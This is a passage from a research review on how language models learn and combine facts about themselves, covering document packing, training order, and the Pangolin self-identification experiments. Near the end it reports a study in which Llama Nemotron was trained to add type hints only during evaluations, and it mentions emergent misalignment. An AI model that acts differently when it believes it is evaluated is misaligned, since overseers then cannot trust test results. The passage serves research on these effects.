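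With ten articles per sequence, Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA fell slightly below its score without packing. Of the titles it recalled, 68% were relevant, compared with 66% without packing, but it got the text wrong for nearly half of the titles it correctly recalled. Prato and colleagues suggest that large packs blend the model's memories of separate articles.

This result also counts against the simple view that accuracy depends mainly on the relevant paragraphs appearing together. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives each question a list of two relevant paragraphs and eight decoys. With random pairs, the two relevant paragraphs share a sequence only one time in nine, whereas a pack of ten always contains both, so ten should have been the best size if that view were right.

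### What made packing help

Prato and colleagues ran further tests on Gemma to find the cause. Packing articles in pairs doubles the number in each batch, so they also compared runs with equal numbers of articles per batch. The packed models still scored 3 to 7 points higher on HotpotQA.

Turning off cross-document attention removed most of the advantage of packing. When trained on pairs of articles in batches of 32 sequences, Gemma scored 63.7% with this attention on and 61.2% with it off. It scored 60.1% when trained on single articles in batches of 64. The derivation predicts nearly equal scores for single articles and for pairs without cross-document attention, because both batches contain 64 articles that the network processes separately. The 1.1-point difference between them is probably noise, since changing only the batch size moved the unpacked scores between 58.6% and 60.1%.

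Changing the packs between epochs also turned out to be essential:

| Gemma 2 2B, two articles per sequence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs every epoch | 63.7 (11.1) | 75.1 (2.0) |
| Same pairs, order reshuffled every epoch | 61.2 (14.9) | 73.2 (3.8) |
| Same pairs in the same order | 57.0 (32.9) | 69.6 (12.6) |
| No packing | 58.6 (15.5) | 69.8 (9.2) |

A network that always sees article B after article A can use A as a cue for the contents of B. At test time A is missing, so the network can't use that cue. Placing B after different articles during training makes any one cue unreliable, so the network has to store B in a form that works without it. Shuffling the order of a fixed pair also helps, because each article then comes first about half the time and the network has to predict it without the other as context.

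If this explanation is right, repeatedly packing the Pangolin documents as a fixed pair might be worse than leaving them apart. It would be better to pack each document about Pangolin's maker with a different document about the company's chatbot in each epoch. Ordinary pretraining offers few chances to do this, because it uses most web pages only once or twice.

Packing also required more training. In batches of 32 sequences, Gemma's loss on the HotpotQA text stopped falling after 1.6 million articles, counting repeats, when the articles were unpacked. It took 1.9 million articles when they were packed in pairs, 2.8 million in fours and 5.5 million in eights. Pairs took 1.7 million when attention between the articles was blocked. Packing also increases the attention computation per article, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. For articles of equal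 length, packing k of them together multiplies this computation by about k.

So the comparison was not data-matched, and some of the benefit may come from the additional passes. Those passes can't explain all of it, though, because packs of eight involved about twice as many articles as packs of four but gave lower accuracy.

### What the questions measured

The experiment can't separate the effect of packing from the effect of choosing related articles, because every pack came from one question's list and the researchers did not try random packs. Also, a model must have trained on a test question's articles to answer it without seeing them, so the packs presumably included articles from the test questions' own lists. Packing would then have shown the model which articles belong together for the test questions, using lists that developers don't have for pretraining text.

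The models also wrote out their recalled articles before answering. For the question about the two film directors in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model would reproduce the articles on both films and both directors, then compare the birth dates it had written. This is a form of chain of thought, despite the term "latent reasoning" in the paper's title, because the facts are in the output when the model combines them. Prato and colleagues report that models did consistently worse when they answered without recalling the articles. The experiment is therefore evidence that packing helps models find and reproduce relevant documents, but it does not establish whether packing helps them combine facts without written steps.

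The HotpotQA scores are even weaker evidence about combining facts, because Yang and colleagues describe the easy questions as mostly single-hop. The 2WikiMultiHopQA scores are more informative because the validation set, on which Prato and colleagues tested, excludes questions that a single-hop model could solve (*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, 2020). Packing improved these scores too, and by more for the Llama models.

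For Pangolin, the results suggest that packing would make a model better at answering "Who makes you, and how does that company's chatbot behave?" if it can write out the facts it has learned. They don't show that packing would make the model reply in German without being asked about the company or its chatbot.

### How often random packing joins two facts

Suppose an epoch contains N documents in random order, with k in each sequence, and that m documents state fact A and another m state fact B. Each A-document has k − 1 neighbours. The chance that a particular B-document is one of them is (k − 1)/(N − 1), and there are m² possible pairs, so the expected number of meetings is about

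m²(k − 1)/N

Realistic values of k depend on document length. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) packed about a billion web documents into 260 million sequences of 2,048 tokens or 65 million sequences of 8,192 tokens, which is roughly 4 or 15 documents per sequence.

| Documents in the epoch (N) | Documents per sequence (k) | Copies of each fact (m) | Expected meetings |
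|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8 | 1 | 0.000000007 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 1,000 | 0.007 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 10,000 | 0.7 |
| 1 billion | 15 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 8 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 10 million | 8 | 10,000 | 70 |

If a billion documents include ten thousand that state fact A and ten thousand that state fact B, there is about an even chance that no training sequence in an epoch contains both facts. Any given A-document has only one chance in 14,000 of sharing a sequence with a B-document, and when they do share one, the A-document comes first only half the time. Each fact would need about 12,000 copies for the expected number of such pairings to reach one. A single article that states both facts would do as much to put them in the same sequence as ten thousand separate articles about each.

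The number of copies has the largest effect in the formula because it is squared. A fact as common as the name of ChatGPT's maker could appear in the same sequence as other common facts many times. But it would also be familiar from many contexts, and models can already combine a new fact with a familiar one without a shared document. Random packing therefore tends to bring together the facts that models are most able to combine without it.

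Two facts are more likely to share a sequence when the dataset is smaller. In a late training stage with ten million documents, a thousand copies of each fact are enough for them to share a sequence 0.7 times on average. Sharing is also more likely if the developer fills each sequence from a single source, such as a news archive, and both facts appear mainly there, because N is then the number of documents in that source.

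### Packing related documents on purpose

Before the experiments on Wikipedia articles, several groups had tried to make neighbouring documents more useful to each other by grouping them by subject. Levine and colleagues followed their theorem about shared sequences with a small test. They pretrained three GPT-2 models of 345 million parameters on Wikipedia for 200,000 steps, then added 20,000 steps in which each sequence combined similar sentences from different places. On 20,000 questions with no text to consult, the number of correct answers rose from under 50 to about 250, which is still only about 1%.

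Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to 235 million web documents in *In-context Pretraining*. They used a retrieval model to find each document's ten nearest neighbours, then ordered the collection so that each document appeared once and, where possible, next to similar ones. They cut this ordering into 8,192-token sequences of related documents. The baseline models trained on the same documents, packed at random, for the same number of steps, so the comparison is close to data-matched.

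Related packing improved the models' use of text in the prompt. On HotpotQA questions with the relevant paragraphs supplied, accuracy rose from 10.5% to 21.9%. But related packing did not help when the models had to answer from memory. They scored 17.0% on a set of real search queries with either kind of packing, and on trivia questions related packing lowered the score from 49.3% to 48.0%.

This is expected if neighbouring documents mostly give the network practice in reading earlier text. The gain on HotpotQA therefore doesn't carry over to out-of-context reasoning. The lack of a gain on memory questions doesn't rule out a benefit either, because most of those questions need only one fact.

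Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, added the missing comparison with blocked attention. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same 150 billion tokens, arranged in four ways. The results below are for sequences of 8,192 tokens.

| Arrangement | Questions answered from memory | HotpotQA with paragraphs in the prompt |
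|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| Random neighbours from the same source | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Related neighbours | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| Cross-document attention blocked | 11.0% | 12.6% |

Blocking attention between documents worked best for memory, and placing related documents next to each other worked best for combining paragraphs in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute the memory gain to the removal of distractions. When they joined two unrelated documents, the models trained without blocking still directed about half their attention to the first document 256 tokens into the second.

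The gain from blocking cross-document attention seems to conflict with the results on Wikipedia articles, where packed models with such attention remembered more than models that saw each article alone. Differences between the experiments may explain this. Prato and colleagues repeated the articles with new neighbours, took the neighbours from lists made for the questions, and fine-tuned the models to recall those articles. Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on general web text, where even the nearest neighbour found by keyword search may have little to do with a document's facts. Their setting is much closer to a large pretraining run, but the Wikipedia experiment may be the better guide for packing a small set of synthetic documents about one company, repeated over several epochs.

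### When packing separates two facts

Packing can also separate facts that an author wrote together, because the usual method cuts the joined text at fixed intervals. If two sentences in a document are g tokens apart, and g is less than the sequence length L, the chance that a cut falls between them is g/L. For sentences 400 tokens apart, the chance is about 20% at a sequence length of 2,048 tokens and 5% at 8,192.

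Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conference announcement that is cut so that the conference's name is in one sequence and its venue is in the next. Their method, best-fit packing, cuts only documents longer than a sequence. It then takes the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each into the sequence where it leaves the least empty space. This produced at most 0.01% more sequences than ordinary cutting.

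Models trained this way made better use of the text in their prompts. On questions where the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, one score rose from 45.6% to 51.0%, and the code the models wrote contained up to 58% fewer references to undefined names. Answers from memory improved much less. Ding and colleagues suspect this is because common facts appear intact in other documents, while rare facts are more likely to be lost. A new model's behaviour may be described in only a few documents, which would make facts about it rare.

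Best-fit packing combines documents by length rather than subject. It helps keep two facts from the same document together, but does nothing to bring together separate documents about Pangolin.

### What developers do now

Recent technical reports describe various packing methods, often more than one within a single run. For Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues joined documents and cut them in the usual way. For the last stage, which taught the models to handle longer texts, they switched to best-fit packing and blocked cross-document attention. Freeburg checked the training scripts and found that only those for this last stage included the setting that blocks cross-document attention.

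Freeburg also reports that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on packed documents without blocking attention between them, and that the developers of Llama 3 found that blocking had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but was important when they continued training on very long sequences. The limited impact is hard to reconcile with the gains that Zhao and colleagues measured in much smaller models. Larger models, or models trained on more data, may learn to ignore unrelated documents in the same sequence.

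Other developers have chosen to block attention throughout. Reflection did so for Beam. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, compares the options and reports that blocking raised the average benchmark score from 43.4% to 44.5%. The final model used blocking, although the comparison was run only on English text.

Developers of programming models now commonly use best-fit packing. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a pilot study in which the method gave steady gains, especially on long tasks, and the model's developers used it with sequences of up to 262,144 tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it at 8,192 tokens to split fewer documents and reduce hallucinations caused by unrelated neighbouring documents.

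In nearly all of these cases, developers treat the influence of one document on another as a nuisance. The main exception is code, where Reflection packed files from the same project together late in training. In a model like Beam, two separate web pages about the model's maker can't affect each other through attention even if they share a sequence. In a model like Olmo 3 they can, but by the calculation above, they would seldom share one.

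### Documents about the model itself

No published experiment appears to have compared ways of packing documents about the model being trained. The closest is *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, in which Minder and colleagues added text expressing an assistant's values throughout pretraining. They packed ordinary web documents into sequences of 2,048 tokens and let attention cross document boundaries. They gave each document with safety annotations its own sequence and filled the rest with padding, so the network had no neighbouring documents to connect it with.

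The researchers inserted a reflection in the assistant's voice into some of the documents. The reflection could draw on the text before it, but they blocked later text from attending to the reflection and numbered the later tokens as if it were absent. This let the network learn to comment on a document without making the document's continuation depend on the comment. The same technique could control which of two packed documents can influence the other, although Minder and colleagues did not use it for that purpose or test other ways of packing.

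A direct experiment would take fairly little compute in fine-tuning. Researchers could invent many companies, each with a named chatbot that has a particular habit. For each company, they would write separate documents about the chatbot by name and about the habit of the company's chatbot. One model would train on packs that pair the two documents from the same company, and another would train on the same documents paired across different companies. Both runs would use fresh documents for each pair in every epoch, and the researchers would repeat both with cross-document attention blocked. They would then address each model by a chatbot's name and check its first reply for the habit, without letting it write out the facts first.

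If packing links the facts, the matched model should show the right habit more often than the mismatched one, and the difference should almost vanish when attention is blocked. The mismatched model might even show the neighbour's habit, replying in French because its chatbot's document kept appearing next to a sentence about French. That would suggest that the network had learned to associate neighbouring documents rather than inferring the habit from the company that connects the facts. To test which of these the matched model had done, the researchers could later teach it one new fact about each company's chatbot, in documents packed on their own, and see whether it acts on that fact too.

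## Facts before their consequences

When two documents are in separate training sequences, the first can affect what the network learns from the second only by changing the weights. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn to draw consequences from facts this way, by training on a consequence of a fact they already know. Their experiments use invented people, cities and animals, so they measure out-of-context reasoning in general. Related experiments by other groups also use ordinary facts, and none of these experiments measures what a model infers about itself.

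### How a stored fact becomes an answer

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 20 sentences like "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then had it complete sentences like "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". They ranked the 20 possible languages by the probability the model gave each, with the most likely ranked 0. The right language would have an average rank of 0 if the model were always correct and 9.5 if it were guessing. Fine-tuning on the cities alone improved that average from 9.25 to 0.

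Fine-tuning supplied only the link from John Doe to Tokyo. The researchers call the components that store this link informative, to distinguish them from the upstream and downstream ones. To find all three groups, they compared the original weights W with the fine-tuned weights W′. If R is the log probability of the right answer, the informative score of a component C is

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

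This score is the improvement from giving the original model only the fine-tuned weights of C. For a downstream component, the researchers kept the original weights but supplied the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. For an upstream component, they measured how much more its output mattered once the later layers had their fine-tuned weights. They approximated all three scores linearly because computing them exactly for every component would take too long.

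The city was represented mainly in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name. The downstream components were in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt. Freezing layers during fine-tuning confirmed this. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still learned where everyone lived, but the average rank of the right language was 6.5. The average rank was 0.1 when only the last 8 layers were frozen.

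The pattern reversed when the new fact was the later step. The researchers taught the model that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. Freezing the late layers now caused more damage than freezing the early ones (6.6 against 0.5). Nobody can tell from a training sentence how a later question will use the fact, and ordinary fine-tuning seems to store it in both the early and late layers.

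### Why the fact would have to come first

The upstream and downstream components worked without further training, so pretraining must have produced them. According to the hypothesis, pretraining could produce them only where facts came before their consequences in the training data.

A toy model shows how much the order could matter. Let u be the strength with which the network has stored one person's city, m the strength of a memorised link from that person directly to the consequence, and w the strength of a shared route from any stored city to its consequence. The network predicts the consequence with strength m + uw, and the loss is ½(m + uw − 1)². If e = 1 − m − uw is the remaining error, a gradient step increases m in proportion to e and w in proportion to ue.

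All three start at 0. If the network trains on the consequences first, u is 0, so w does not change and m rises to 1. Training on the facts afterwards raises u, but w stays at 0. When the network later learns where a new person lives, it cannot infer what follows from that.

Now suppose the facts come first and u stays at 1. Training on each person's consequence pushes that person's m and the shared w equally. Because w gets a push from all N people, it ends at N/(N + 1). With 80 people, w is about 0.99 and each m is about 0.01, so the network predicts the consequence for a new person with a strength of about 0.99.

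The toy model also suggests that repeating a consequence does not always help. Once the network has fully memorised the consequence, e is 0, and showing the same sentence again after presenting the fact has no effect on w. Changing w would then require new consequences, or old ones that the network had not fully memorised.

### Three orders of the same data

To test the hypothesis, Feng and colleagues invented a kind of consequence that the model could not have learned in pretraining. They assigned an animal to each of 20 cities and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The training data contained both the fact and its consequence for 80 people, and the model saw every sentence eight times. One run shuffled facts and consequences together, another finished all eight passes through the facts before starting the consequences, and a third did the reverse.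 All three runs used the same data, but they were small, at about 160 gradient steps each.

OLMo learned its training sentences in all three orders. The researchers then taught each model the "dax" facts for 20 new people and tested it on each person's animal, which no training sentence about that person had mentioned. The experiment therefore tested the order of the first 80 people's sentences. That order determined whether the model learned a way of getting from a city to its animal that it could apply to new people.

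The shuffled and facts-first models ranked the right animals much higher than the consequences-first model did. The consequences-first model still improved slightly as it learned the new facts, so another mechanism, which the researchers have not identified, must also contribute.

A simpler possible explanation is that the effect of training on animal sentences had faded in the consequences-first model. That model was trained on city sentences for the second half of its run, while the other two were trained on animal sentences until the end. The consequences-first model could still complete the animal sentences from training, which counts against this explanation, but another experiment provides better evidence.

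### Moving the route into another model

If the facts come first, the model should learn the facts in the first half of the run and the route from city to animal in the second. The change in the weights over the second half should then contain the route. Feng and colleagues added this change to another copy of OLMo, which had learned the same 80 people with their cities reassigned:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,I − W_F)

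F stands for the original facts, I for their consequences and F′ for the reassigned facts. Suppose F pairs John Doe with Tokyo, and F′ pairs Jane Doe with Tokyo instead. If the change contains only memorised sentences, the combined model should still connect the tiger with John. If it contains a link from Tokyo to the tiger, the model should connect the tiger with Jane.

The animal that fitted a person's reassigned city had an average rank of 9.13 before the graft and 1.13 after it. As a control, the researchers grafted the change from a model that had trained on the consequences without learning the facts first, which gave an average rank of 8.38. The control model had practised the animal sentences too, so fading practice cannot explain the difference. The main graft also carried over some memorised sentences, since the original animals had an average rank of 3.30.

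The results depend heavily on the learning rate. With eight passes through the data and averages over five seeds, the grafted OLMo's rank for the reassigned animals was 5.2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 1.7 at 3 × 10⁻⁶, 3.6 at 10⁻⁵ and 5.6 at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Other models did worse even at their best of 16 combinations of learning rate and number of passes:

| Model | Reassigned animals, after graft | Original animals, after graft | Reassigned animals, control |
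|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 4.6 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 1.7 | 9.3 |

In the last three models, the graft transferred the memorised sentences better than it transferred the route, and the effect of order was also weaker. Facts-first training did at least as well as consequences-first training, but at some settings the two were similar and both beat chance. The direction of the effect therefore held across four model families, but its size is hard to predict for a real pretraining run, where the learning rate changes throughout. Because shuffling was enough for OLMo to learn the route, an ordinary shuffled run should already get most of the benefit.

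### When the facts came first and the questions still failed

Putting facts first failed badly in an older experiment. In 2023, for an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. The models also trained on questions about half of the people and were tested on questions about the other half. When they mixed the questions with the biographies throughout training, a model with 124 million parameters answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly. When all the biographies came first, it answered 9.7% correctly, even though it could recite the biographies. Larger models and over a thousand passes through the text made little difference.

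The problem was how the network had stored the facts. Each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, so the network could predict an employer from the preceding sentences without linking it to the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the employer from the network's activations, and it was right about 2% of the time until the network reached the word just before the employer. A question supplies only the name, from which the network could retrieve almost nothing.

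Giving each person five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, raised accuracy in the biographies-first order to 96.6%. Facts could therefore come first, provided the network had stored them under the person's name. Adding another 100,000 people with varied biographies also raised accuracy for people with only one biography, from 4.4% to 86.8%.

Mehri and Schütze reported a similar pattern for real facts in current models in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026). They took relations that the models knew from pretraining, such as the continent a place is in, and assigned an animal to each answer. If Europe was the crab, they fine-tuned a model on "Paris → crab" and similar pairs, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it gave "crab" for Munich. The models had learned the facts before the animal pairs in every case,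 but some relations carried over to new subjects much better than others.

The best predictor of success was how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The model's accuracy in stating the original facts correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74, and at 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the classifier's accuracy. The models' wrong answers were also among the classifier's top three 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects.

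Mehri and Schütze did not change how a model stored a relation, so something else, such as more varied pretraining text, could have caused both the readable activations and the success. But their result fits the one from the biographies, and together they qualify the hypothesis about order. A fact learned earlier probably also has to be in a form that later training can use, and it may not be in that form even if the model can state it.

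### Questions before documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, seem to recommend the opposite order. They wanted Llama 2 to answer questions about Wikipedia articles on films from 2023, most of which were new to it. They had 1,720 training articles with questions, and 256 test articles whose questions never appeared in training. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model did on the test questions:

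| Training order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Test articles only | 27.6% |
| All articles, then training questions | 30.3% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% |
| Training questions, then training articles, then test articles | 32.5% |
| Training questions and articles mixed, then test articles | 45.4% |
| Training questions, then questions and articles mixed, then test articles | 48.1% |
| Each training article right after its own questions, then test articles | 38.2% |
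| Each training article right before its own questions, then test articles | 27.2% |

Most of the table is consistent with Feng and colleagues. In the two best arrangements, the model practised on some articles and their questions before it saw the test articles. This is like learning about the first 80 people before the 20 new ones. In the usual recipe, all the articles come before the questions, so the model stores the test articles before it gets any practice. The practice also carried over to other subjects. Models that had practised on articles about other topics answered 36.9% of the film questions, compared with 23.6% for the usual recipe.

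The possible conflict is in the last two rows. If a question counts as a consequence of its article, it should come second, but the score was 11 points higher when the question came first.

This is probably because these questions state the facts. "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?", with the answer "Jennifer Lame", gives the whole fact in its simplest form. The article has the same fact in the middle of a dense paragraph, in a sentence that doesn't name the film. A network that has already learned the answer can learn from the article how such sentences relate to the film they are about. In effect, the plain statement of the fact comes before the harder text. By contrast, "John Doe wug the tiger" doesn't mention Tokyo, so no amount of training on it could teach a model where John Doe belongs.

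On this reading, Jiang and colleagues found a good order for learning to store facts from difficult text, and Feng and colleagues found a good order for learning to draw further conclusions from facts already stored, so the results do not contradict each other. This explanation is untested. One test would be to add two-hop questions, such as where the editor of *Oppenheimer* was born, to the film experiment. If the explanation is right, simple questions should still work best before the articles, and two-hop questions after them.

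The order mattered much less when Jiang and colleagues trained the model on all the articles three times, alternating each article with its questions. The model scored 45.9% with questions first and 43.2% with articles first. After the first pass, nearly every article has its questions both before and after it, so the two schedules are almost the same. With roughly 1,260 test questions, the sampling error of the difference is about 2 points, so this 2.7-point gap may be due to chance, while the 11-point gap is too large for that.

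### Learning which statements to use

Earlier training can also influence which later statements a model relies on. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave historical figures random aliases. A training document might say that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and each such definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted definitions with one tag, so that "xyz" was a queen, and never fitted definitions with the other.

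The researchers then fine-tuned the model, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. The model learned these definitions equally easily under either tag, but afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 seeds. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed what the model learned from later text.

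When a tag was right about 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on the evidence. It used false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

It is unclear why this happens. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, a gradient step on a definition with the reliable tag pointed in a direction closer to that of a step on the matching questions. Learning the definition would then also improve the answers. But when the researchers asked the model directly what an alias stood for, definitions with a tag it had never seen worked even better than those with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust.

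The study is weak evidence about order, because the effect was just as strong when the researchers shuffled the two stages together. It shows that a model can learn from one set of facts and consequences how to treat another set. Feng and colleagues later explained this in more detail for two-hop questions. The word order within a definition mattered more than the order of the stages. The effect disappeared when the alias came after the name, as expected from the reversal curse.

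### Predictions for facts about the model

None of these experiments taught a model facts about itself, so their implications for self-inference are predictions.

Suppose the pretraining text names the makers of many chatbots, and other documents mention details that depend on the maker, such as how long a chatbot's conversations stay in storage. If the corpus is shuffled, the network should learn to connect a chatbot to its maker and the maker to its policies. The new model's name usually appears later, in midtraining or post-training. This order is favourable because the network has learned to make those connections before it sees the new fact. A few late documents stating that Latent AI makes Pangolin might let the model work out how long Pangolin's conversations stay in storage, provided it already knew Latent AI's policy. If both facts were new, the inference would be harder, as in the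 experiments on Russ and Hay.

A developer who removed text about AI from pretraining would also remove this practice. After training on the same late documents, the model might then be able to say who makes Pangolin but unable to draw any conclusion from that fact.

A real self-inference also has to start from "I", because users rarely address an assistant by name. Pretraining gives a model little practice at connecting "I" to what it has stored about one chatbot, because the first-person text comes from millions of different people. The model has to get that practice from conversations with the assistant, and the mechanism implies that these should come after the documents about who the assistant is. If the model trains on "I keep conversations for 30 days" before it has stored anything about Pangolin, it can only memorise the reply. An assistant with a single name may be able to rely on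 memorised replies anyway. Training it under many names, each with different facts, would make memorisation less useful, as having 80 people did in the toy model.

It is a separate question whether descriptions of an assistant should also come before demonstrations of its behaviour, but *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use declarative facts from earlier training to make inferences about procedural data.

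The work on readable facts suggests that, before adding any documents, a developer could check whether a linear classifier can read a chatbot's maker from the base model's activations for well-known chatbots. If it can, new facts that build on the maker should generalise well. If it can't, more varied documents about chatbots and their makers might help more than a different order. Similarly, if a company's documentation has proved accurate about its earlier models, a new model may more readily absorb what the company says about it, including false statements.

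One result about order concerns a model's own history. *Fresh in memory* fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that a linear classifier could use the model's activations to tell entities learned early from those learned late. It was about 90% accurate, including on entities it had not trained on. After further fine-tuning to name the stage, the model could do so for new entities about 80% of the time. Differences in activation size, loss or confidence did not seem to explain this. The model's reports aren't self-inference, because it was trained to give them. But a network that retains information about when it learned something could in principle learn to prefer recent statements about itself to outdated ones.

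The animal experiment would need few changes to test self-inference directly. The 80 people could become 80 chatbots, the cities could become invented companies, and the animals could become facts that follow from the company, such as which organisation tests its models. After training in each of the three orders, every model would learn who makes a new chatbot, Pangolin, and then train on the same unrelated text so that no order benefited from recency. The researchers would tell the model in a system prompt that it is Pangolin, then ask "Who tests you?" In a separate conversation without the system prompt, they would ask "Who tests Pangolin?" If the facts-first model could answer only the second question, it would have learned to draw consequences about chatbots without learning to apply them to itself.

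## Describing the assistant before training its behaviour

A developer can train a model on documents that describe an assistant and on examples of that assistant's replies. If networks learn to draw consequences from facts they have already stored, the documents should come first. The model might then infer from the replies that it is the assistant described in the documents. One experiment on this question tests identity directly by asking the model its name. The others measure dispositions, such as which option an assistant chooses or how often it misbehaves.

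### Working out a name from behaviour

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson used two chatbots from the original Pangolin experiments: Pangolin, which answers in German, and Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers. They added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. For each chatbot, they wrote five question-and-answer pairs about its behaviour and expanded these to 300. They checked that no pair contained an example of the behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the pairs.

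The original experiments gave the model a name and looked for the behaviour. Here the model had to infer the name from the behaviour, which is a form of abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The reversal curse could have prevented this, but the descriptions ran in both directions. Some described what Pangolin does, and others named Pangolin as the chatbot to use for replies in German.

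The first experiment put the examples of behaviour in the prompt. Each conversation began with exchanges in which the assistant replied as one of the chatbots would. The user then asked a version of "What is your name and how do you behave?" After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It named Axolotl, the next most common answer, less than 1% of the time.

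However, GPT-4o had already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no examples. None of the descriptions said that the model was Pangolin, so training on them was enough to make it use the chatbot's name. The German replies raised the odds from about 1 to 1 to at least 5 to 1, a real effect but smaller than the 84% suggests.

GPT-4o failed with the other two chatbots. It did not recognise itself as Albatross, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after a series of vowel-heavy replies than after none. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but they could infer the behaviour from the conversation, so a correct description is weak evidence that they used what they had learned in training.

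In the second experiment, the researchers moved the examples into training and used only Axolotl, because the share of words beginning with a vowel can rise gradually. They sorted sample replies into seven groups, from 30–40% vowel words to over 90%, and fine-tuned the models on 50 replies from each group in turn. No reply mentioned Axolotl. GPT-4o reached an average of 50% vowel words after four rounds if it had trained on the descriptions, and after seven if it had not. The descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

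GPT-4o also called itself Axolotl increasingly often until the second round. The rate then mostly fell, and from the sixth round it was lower than before the first. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on other text. But the descriptions' effect on behaviour became clear only in the fourth round. The model was behaving more like Axolotl while becoming less likely to say it was Axolotl, so its behaviour can't have depended much on claiming the name.

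The descriptions came first in every run because the researchers were following the results of Feng and colleagues on facts and their consequences. The comparison models had no descriptions, so the experiment measures the effect of adding them and does not test the reverse order.

It is also unclear how GPT-4o got from German replies to "Pangolin". It might have inferred the description from the replies and then retrieved the name that went with it. Or training might have associated the name with everything to do with speaking German. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers suggest asking questions that an association between behaviour and name wouldn't be enough to answer, such as which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the model has the same name as an amphibian.

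### Training examples as evidence about a character

The persona selection model gives a reason to expect descriptions to change what a model learns from examples. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a network a distribution over characters, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It may be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then updates these hypotheses, with each training example as evidence. If c is a character and the example is a reply y to a prompt x, the update is roughly

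P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Training on a reply gives more weight to characters who would probably have given it, and less to the others. A programmer who adds a security flaw that nobody asked for is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. This would explain emergent misalignment. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same code is only evidence of obedience, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also discuss a model trained to use archaic names for birds, which began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century and said that the United States had 38 states.

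Documents about the Assistant provide evidence too. Marks and colleagues explain the original Pangolin result this way, as well as an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025). Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when a prompt stated that it was being evaluated, or when it could infer this. This is closer to situational awareness than the other results here, because the model had to apply a fact about itself to its current circumstances.

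Some evidence from inside networks also fits the theory. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits, and found that directions from early in pretraining could still steer the fully trained assistant. Post-training evidently reuses these directions, but it could do so for separate traits without selecting a whole character.

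### Why the order could matter

A reader commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues gave an example of how earlier text could change what a model learns from later examples. Suppose a model trains on documents about an AI assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. If it then trains on replies in which it likes the beach, it should also become more likely to say that it likes football. If there are also documents about Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch Golden Age art and the beach, the replies fit John and Sam equally well, so the model's taste in sport should depend on what it read about them earlier. The commenter wondered what would happen if the model trained on John first and Sam second.

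Taken literally, the formula predicts the order would make no difference. An ideal learner that saw the replies about the beach before any mention of John could go back to them later and match them to him. But a network can't do this, because it keeps only the changes that the replies made to its weights.

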